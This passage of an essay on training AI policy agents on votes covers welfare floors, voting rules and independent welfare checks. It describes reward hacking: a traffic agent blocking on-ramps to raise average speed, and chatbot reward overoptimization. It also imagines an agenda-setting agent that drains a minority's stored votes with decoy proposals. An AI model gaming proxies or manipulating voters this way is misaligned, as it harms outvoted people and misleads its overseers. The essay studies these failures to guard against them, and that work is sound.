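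$$p\,g\,v - c\,v^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad v = \frac{p}{2c}\,g.$$

If people vote in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, an offer wins when it raises the group's total. The offer of 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 would get 3 units of support against 40 units of opposition.

This corrects the waste in majority voting but guarantees nothing to the worst off. An offer of 41, 41, 41, 0 and 0 coins raises the total from 100 to 123, so it wins by 63 units to 40, even though two people lose everything.

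Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion. If $m$ people with the same stake agree to vote as a bloc, each counts the others' stakes as well as their own and casts $m$ times as many votes. Take an offer of 32, 32, 32, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to 96. It loses 36 to 40 if people vote independently, but wins 108 to 40 if the three gainers collude. If the two losers collude as well, it still wins 108 to 80, because quadratic voting again favours the larger group when both sides are organised.

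If voters pay with money, the rich can afford more votes. Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits solves that, but if there is only one decision, people have no reason to save credits, so the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

With storable votes, each person gets a stock of votes to use across a series of decisions and can save them for the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose five people each get five votes for five decisions. A majority of three then has 15 votes, and a minority of two has 10. If the majority spends three votes on each decision, the minority can win two decisions by spending five votes on each of those two.

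In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman predict that a minority will win only when it cares strongly and the majority cares weakly, so total welfare falls little or even rises. Their experiments confirmed the predictions. People don't need to work out the ideal strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, participants departed from the theoretical strategies but spent more votes when they cared more, and total welfare came very close to the theoretical level.

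Studies based on real ballot questions reach similar conclusions. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used survey responses to estimate what would happen if every voter had one bonus vote to add to a contest of their choice. When the minority had particularly intense preferences, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and its victories raised total welfare 85% to 95% of the time. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2020) simulated elections on four California initiatives using data from two samples of residents. Both storable votes and quadratic voting raised their measure of welfare and reduced inequality compared with majority voting. According to *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, a discussion paper on the same study, quadratic voting produced more minority victories and higher average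 welfare, but also more cases in which the minority won and the electorate as a whole was worse off as a result.

None of these elections included an agent that chose what people voted on. Such an agent could propose several alarming policies first, let the minority use up its saved votes defeating them, and then propose the policy it was aiming to pass. It would need to be rewarded over the whole series of votes to learn this strategy, but storable votes only make sense over a series.

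Cumulative voting, a related system for elections with several open seats, gives each voter one vote per seat and lets them cast several for the same candidate. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that supports the prediction that this system raises the minority's turnout relative to the majority's when voting is costly. Training an agent on such votes would include the preferences of more of the people it might otherwise neglect.

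A group choosing public projects can divide the budget among voters before the vote. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) describes the method of equal shares, in which each voter controls an equal part of the budget. With 100 coins and five voters, two people control 40 coins between them, however the other three vote. The method often leaves part of the budget unspent. Organisers may then spend the remainder on the most popular projects, which brings back majority rule for that part.

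### Equal treatment by design

The Democratic AI network has a protection built into its structure. Koster and colleagues call the network "slot equivariant", meaning that if two players swap seats, their payouts swap too. Two players with the same endowment and contribution must therefore receive the same payout. The network also has no memory, so it can't penalize someone for contributing little in an earlier round.

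This fully protects the five voters if the agent has no information that distinguishes them. It would then have to offer everyone the same amount, so it could win votes only by making everyone better off.

The protection disappears if a minority differs from the majority in an input the network uses. The mechanism trained on rational players used the same kind of network, yet it neglected head players, whom it could identify by their 10 coins.

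Removing endowments from the network's inputs would make such discrimination harder, but it would also prevent the agent from learning the liberal egalitarian idea at the centre of its mechanism. A tail player who contributes 4 coins out of 4 would look the same as a head player who contributes 4 out of 10. The head player would not be completely hidden either, since in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group anyone who contributes 5 coins or more must be the head player. Equal treatment can also prevent an agent from helping a minority. If an ill person needs more coins than the others but illness is not among the inputs, the agent cannot take that need into account.

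### Is winning a majority democratic?

Koster and colleagues said the tyranny of the majority had no straightforward solutions. They suggested combining votes with hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, but said they were "not advocating for or against such an approach".

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They argue that "democracy is more than majority rule" and draw on three theories of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter emphasised competition between political leaders, Robert Dahl emphasised organised groups that press their members' interests, and Jürgen Habermas emphasised deliberation, in which people may change their minds after hearing good arguments. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences leaves out all three. Sætra and colleagues also worry that such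 systems could help bring about a technocracy in which power passes to the companies that own the data and computers.

The objection is partly a dispute about a word, and Koster and colleagues already answer some of the worry about technocracy by leaving the decision to adopt a mechanism to elected representatives. But the objection also matters to a losing minority, because players in the Democratic AI game couldn't negotiate over the mechanism. They could only contribute less or vote against it. In an ordinary legislature, the two people who would get nothing could offer one of the other three a better deal, or persuade one of them that the offer was unjust.

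Sætra and colleagues do not show that organisation and deliberation would protect minorities better than a floor would. They acknowledge that powerful groups can dominate a pluralist system, and the same things that make a poor minority easy to exploit may also make it bad at organising.

By 2025, several of the Democratic AI researchers had accepted much of the criticism. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that a simple majority rule risks disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views, and that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", which overlooks deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They suggested choosing stakeholders carefully, selecting representatives by lot, using more sophisticated voting rules, and helping people deliberate with language models. These proposals are sensible, but they concern who takes part and how, and none of them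 limits how much a person can lose.

### Who sets the floor?

The choice of protection matters. The table shows what would happen to the same offers under four different protections if people vote according to their own payments.

| Offer | 90% floor | Four of five votes | Quadratic voting | Higher product than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 21, 21, 0, 0 | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
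| 26, 26, 26, 26, 0 | blocks | allows | allows | blocks |
| 32, 32, 32, 32, 17 | blocks | allows | allows | allows |
| 41, 41, 41, 0, 0 | blocks | blocks | allows | blocks |

The protections give the same verdict only on the offer that nearly everyone would call bad. For the other offers, choosing a protection means deciding how much one person may lose for the sake of the rest, which is the question the votes were supposed to settle.

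How much a welfare floor protects minorities depends on its level. A floor at 80% of the baseline would allow 32, 32, 32, 32 and 17, while a floor at 100% would block even 30, 30, 30, 30 and 19. What the floor is measured against matters even more. Suppose the baseline gives one person 60 coins and the other four 10 each. A floor at 90% of each person's baseline mostly preserves this distribution, because it guarantees the rich person 54 of the 100 coins and leaves at most 11.5 for each of the others. A floor of 18 coins for everyone would instead require a large transfer from the rich person.

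Protections for groups also require someone to define the groups. If the first three people form one group and the last two another, payments of 20, 20, 20, 40 and 0 coins give both groups an average of 20, which would satisfy a rule that compares averages even though the last person gets nothing.

Brodkey and colleagues reduce this difficulty with a method that gives a welfare guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so researchers can list many. It also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group, so protecting a group that makes up 2% of the population takes about ten times as much data as protecting one that makes up 20%. Researchers must name the groups before training and know who belongs to them, and the method guarantees nothing to unlisted groups.

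Setting a floor for each person avoids having to define groups. Researchers still have to choose its level and reference point, but voters decide everything above it, so researchers decide much less than they would by writing a complete definition of fairness into the reward. They already choose the baseline and whom to sample, and a floor adds one more choice, which outsiders can see and dispute unusually easily.

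Letting people vote on the floor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the three people who expect to gain from a low floor can outvote the other two. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people should agree on the rules before they know which side of later decisions they will be on, an idea much like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be any of the five has a good reason to want a floor, because an offer of 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0 gives them the same 20 coins on average as the baseline but adds a one-in-five chance of getting nothing.

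Researchers could test this in the Democratic AI game, where chance decides who becomes the head player, by having some groups vote on a floor before endowments are assigned and others vote afterwards. If the early-voting groups chose similar floors, while head and tail players in the late-voting groups disagreed, an early vote would be a reasonable way to set the floor. A government would find it much harder to hold such a vote, because real taxpayers already know roughly how rich they are.

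## How can an approved policy be checked against an independent measure of welfare?

A welfare floor limits how much one person can lose, but it doesn't show whether the winning policy was good for the group. A policy can meet the floor, win the vote and still leave people worse off than an earlier version of the same agent would have. Researchers need a measure of welfare independent of the votes to detect this.

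Evaluators can make a measure of welfare independent by fixing it before training, keeping it out of the reward, and basing it on outcomes instead of opinions. If they choose among a dozen measures after training, they will probably find one that makes the policy look good. If the measure is part of the reward, the agent will learn to raise it whether or not people are better off. Someone who misjudged a policy when voting will probably misjudge it again in a questionnaire.

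Democratic AI calculated the surplus and the Gini coefficient from players' actual earnings and rewarded the agent for neither, so both could serve as checks on the policy. In the common-pool game the surplus was the reward, so only the Gini coefficient could serve as a check.

Researchers can easily make a welfare measure less independent by accident. Suppose they train twenty agents on votes and keep the one that scores highest on welfare. Part of that score is luck, so they have to measure the agent's welfare score again with new people. Simulated outcomes aren't an independent check if the agent was trained on the same simulated people. In Democratic AI, only tests with real players showed that the mechanism trained on simulated rational players would shrink the fund.

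### One number is not enough

The table compares four measures on some of the earlier offers, plus one that halves everybody's payment.

| Payments to the five people | Total | Gini | Lowest payment | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 21, 21, 21, 0, 0 | 63 | 0.40 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 15.8 |
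| 32, 32, 32, 32, 17 | 145 | 0.08 | 17 | 26.8 |

The total shows the loss in the third row but not the one in the second, where everyone else gains at one person's expense. The Gini coefficient shows the inequality in the second row, but it is 0, indicating perfect equality, when everyone loses half their coins. The lowest payment falls in the last row, even though four people gain 12 coins each and the fifth loses only 3.

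The sum of square roots ranks these five offers sensibly, but it would also rise if an offer ruined one person and the others gained enough. Researchers therefore do better to report the total, the lowest payment and a sum with diminishing returns together. They should also say in advance which measure takes priority if the three rank policies differently. All of these measures count only coins, so none would show that a policy made people richer by exhausting them.

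### Finding the point where votes and welfare part

Researchers need to plot votes and welfare throughout training, because a single comparison at the end can't show whether votes stopped tracking welfare along the way. The best-known curves of this kind come from work on chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimizing more and more strongly for an imperfect reward.

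Asking people to judge every version of a chatbot would have been too expensive, so one experiment used a large neural network's scores in place of human judgments. The network labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. Smaller networks learned to predict those labels, and their predictions became the reward. As optimisation continued, the reward kept rising, but the large network's score rose at first and then fell.

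The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chatbot's behaviour has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence). The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the bracket, which makes the decline more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

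With made-up values of $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at 8 at $d = 4$, falls to 6 at $d = 6$, and returns to 0 at $d = 8$. A researcher who compared only the version at $d = 6$ with the starting point would see an improvement of 6 and approve it, without learning that an earlier version scored 8.

Checking a policy agent requires separate curves for predicted votes, real votes and welfare. Gao and colleagues used a large network to stand in for human labels, and they note that their set-up leaves out any gap between those labels and what people really want. Their curves therefore correspond only to the gap between predicted and real votes. If predicted votes rise while real votes fall, the virtual players are predicting votes poorly, and better ones might help. A more accurate model of voters could make things worse if real votes rise while welfare falls, because votes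 themselves have then stopped tracking welfare.

To draw the curves, researchers could save ten versions of the agent during training and have new groups of people play under each version and the baseline. At 200 people per version, that takes 2,000 participants, not many more than the 1,656 who took part in training HCMD-zero. Each point will be uncertain, so a single dip in welfare is weak evidence. A steady decline over several versions while real votes keep rising is good evidence of a Goodhart effect.

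### Who lost, and did they know?

An average can hide harm to a small group, so researchers should also report results by group. Most experiments are too small for this. In a test of 200 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 10 members. If payments within the group have a standard deviation of 5 coins, the margin of error on their average is about 3.6 coins either way, compared with 0.7 coins for the whole sample. A loss of 2 coins per member, a tenth of the baseline, could easily go unnoticed.

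Measuring that group's average to within 1 coin requires testing nearly 100 of its members. To reach that many, researchers would have to test about 2,000 people chosen at random or deliberately recruit extra members of the group. Rare disasters are even harder to find. If a policy ruins one in ten members of the group, a sample of 10 members has a 35% chance of including none of the people it ruins.

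Checking many groups for harm makes false alarms more likely. If researchers test 20 groups by the usual 5% standard, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look harmed by luck. Researchers can retest any group that looks harmed, using new people from that group.

Researchers should also compare voters' estimated gains with their actual gains, as in the test for misleading messages. This distinguishes policies that fool people from policies that exploit a minority. When a mechanism took 10 coins from everyone unnoticed and visibly paid back 8, all five supporters expected a gain but lost 2 coins each. Under the offer of 25, 25, 25, 25 and 0, everyone can estimate their own payment correctly, and only the person who gets nothing is worse off and votes against it. The share of supporters who end up worse off is 100% in the first case and zero in the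 second.

Researchers must observe each person under both policies to know what that person gained. If each person can try only one, researchers can assign the policies at random and compare average welfare, but they can't tell which people were made worse off.

Some losses appear only after the vote, as they did under the policy that emptied its fund in round 11. Researchers should set the date of a follow-up before training, so that nobody can stop measuring while the results look good. The follow-up should include people who joined the group after the vote.

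Evaluators also have to trace people who leave the study. If a policy leaves the fifth person with nothing and that person drops out, the other four average 25 coins, and the policy appears to have gained everyone 5 coins.

### Can training keep the gap small?

Researchers can try to keep votes correlated with welfare by limiting how far the agent moves from a policy they already know. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under some familiar "base policy". They define reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and ending up with a worse true result than the base policy. This test is stricter than checking whether the true result has passed its peak, because an agent that passed the peak but still beat the base policy would not count as reward hacking.

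One of their simulations closely resembles a majority that gains by harming a minority. In it, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, since faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. An agent rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Cars on the motorway sped up, while those on the ramps stopped and their commutes became arbitrarily long.

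Laidlaw and colleagues ran similar tests on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a chatbot. The table shows the true score in each, where higher is better. The units differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, best limit | Trained on true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
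| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not done |

Every agent did much worse than the base policy with no limit, but better than it with the right limit. In the pandemic task, though, the agent achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

It matters whether the limit applies to the agent's actions or to the situations they lead to. Developers of chatbots usually penalise a model for choosing actions that the original model would rarely choose. In the insulin task, this penalty didn't improve on the base policy, because doses only slightly lower than usual together pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalising unusual situations as well as, or instead of, unusual actions. A policy agent that pays out slightly more than usual from a shared fund raises the same problem,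 since each payment looks normal while the balance falls to zero.

They also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true goal under the base policy, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from the usual ones. With both gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

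If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain and $\chi^2$ are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the agent may have done harm.

The guarantee doesn't remove the need for an independent measure of welfare. Researchers need one to estimate the correlation, and they also needed one to produce the results in the table, which use the strength of limit that gave the best true score. The bound also concerns a single number, so if that number is total earnings, the agent can satisfy the bound while ruining a minority. If the base policy is unfair, keeping the agent close to it will preserve much of the unfairness.

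Evidence from chatbots is less encouraging about limiting how far a policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on this movement worked like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better true score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate network to predict them. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

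The safe distance also depends on how many votes researchers have collected. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter network in the role of the people. It implies that researchers should loosen the limit only in step with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it doubles the permitted divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Even that gain is in what the votes measure, which may not be welfare.

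### Training on welfare directly

If votes are an unreliable guide to welfare, researchers could reward the agent for welfare directly. The best-known attempt is the tax simulation in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). Four or ten simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses to earn coins. A planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner and workers are all neural networks. Each worker learns to maximise its own income, with diminishing returns, minus the effort of earning it.

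In the main experiments the planner's reward was equality times productivity. For $N$ workers,

$$\text{reward} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \text{total coins}.$$

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which computes optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. The formula assumes that each worker makes a single decision that doesn't affect the others. In a simple economy where this holds, the planner learned nearly the same rates as the formula. In the house-building economy, where workers trade with one another, the planner's score was over 12% higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten.

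The planner achieved this although high earners learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. It also beat a version of the US federal tax schedule in five of the six layouts. In the sixth, the difference could have been due to chance. But the score was also the planner's reward, so these results show that training worked and are not an independent check on welfare.

The results for real people are less clear. An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested the learned taxes with human players. The taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula and did better on a measure that favours the poor. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal". They also doubt that voters would accept such high tax rates, but this seems to apply to some of the learned schedules more than others, because Zheng and colleagues report low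 rates on several brackets in their four-worker economy.

Voters might also struggle to understand the taxes. The learned schedule in that economy put its highest rates on middle incomes, and Zheng and colleagues say that such schedules are hard to explain intuitively because the environments are too complex. They don't consider the results ready for real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions more generally that such successes depend on accurate simulators.

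### A welfare formula is also a proxy

Equality times productivity sounds like a reasonable definition of welfare, but it has an odd consequence. If five people's coins, from poorest to richest, are $x_1$ to $x_5$, multiplying out the formula gives

$$\text{reward} = 2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 0\,x_5.$$

The formula gives no weight to the richest person's coins. Payments of 30, 20, 20, 20 and 20 score 100, the same as 20 each, so a planner trained on this formula would lose no reward by destroying the richest person's extra 10 coins. The formula also leaves out effort, so although workers in the simulation dislike labour, the planner gains no reward by reducing it.

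Other welfare formulas also leave things out. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained designers for tasks that included taxation and defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns. An agent with that reward would score the same whether five people were paid 20 coins each or four were paid 25 and the fifth nothing. Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a sum of utilities weighted by the inverse of each worker's income. This measure counts effort and favours the poor, but someone still had to choose the weights.

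A measure that works well as a check can fail once an agent trains on it. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem in their chatbot test, where they used a large network's score as the true goal. They had found that a chatbot could exploit that score too, so they didn't train one on it, and the last cell of the table above has no score.

### Three ways to combine votes and welfare

Researchers can train an agent on votes and check welfare, train it on welfare and require a vote, or train it on both.

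Training the agent on votes and using welfare only to check the resulting policy keeps the welfare measure independent. But the check can only reject a policy, not steer training towards a better one. It also becomes less reliable if researchers keep retraining until a policy passes. If each harmful policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. Each new attempt therefore needs new participants and a stricter standard.

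If the agent is trained on a welfare measure and its policy must then win a vote, the vote serves as the independent check. Voters still misjudge their payoffs, but the agent hasn't searched through thousands of policies for the ones they misjudge most. They can also object to things the welfare formula leaves out, such as exhausting work. But a majority may reject a good policy, as most participants in Valencia did. For example, paying five voters 19, 19, 19, 60 and 60 scores higher than paying them 20 each on total earnings, the sum of square roots, and equality times productivity, but it loses the vote three to two.

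Training the agent on both votes and a welfare measure, for example by adding the lowest payment to the expected votes, steers it away from policies that do badly on either. Neither can then serve as an independent check, so researchers need another measure that was not used in training, such as people's earnings a year later.

Training on welfare and requiring a vote seems safer when welfare is mostly money and researchers can record it, because they can fix a gap in a formula more easily than they can change how voters think. When people care about things that nobody has managed to write down, votes contain information that a formula lacks, so it makes more sense to train on votes and check welfare afterwards.

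### Who decides when they conflict?

If a policy does well on welfare but loses the vote, the simplest response is not to adopt it. People keep the rules they have, and researchers can explain the policy better and try again. A policy that wins the vote but fails the welfare check is harder to handle.

The democratic objection to overruling such a vote is that people are entitled to choose a policy that makes them poorer. They may think it fairer, or resent the alternative, but a measure based on coins would count their choice as a mistake either way. Whoever picks the measure also gains power that nobody voted to give them. A body that used equality times productivity could strike down a popular policy using a formula that gives no weight to the richest person's income. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the fear of an "algocracy", in which machines rather than citizens' votes decide the rules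 of society. Overturning votes on the basis of a welfare score would be a step in that direction.

The case for overruling an approved policy is that a vote expresses consent only from the people who voted for the policy, and only if they knew what they were choosing. The two people who get nothing under payouts of 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 did not consent, and neither did anyone who joins a group after its fund has run out.

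Comparing voters' estimates with their real payoffs helps to show whether they understood how the policy would affect them. If supporters knew they would lose coins and voted for the policy anyway, overruling them is hard to justify. If they expected to gain coins but lost them, the better remedy is to publish the results and hold another vote, which leaves the decision with them. The Valencia experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since opposition to the tax fell once people had experience with it.

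A second vote won't help an outvoted minority, because the majority made no mistake for it to correct. Only a limit that binds the majority, such as a welfare floor agreed on beforehand, can protect the minority. The body that enforces the floor needs no theory of welfare and has much less discretion, because it only has to check whether anyone received less than the agreed amount.
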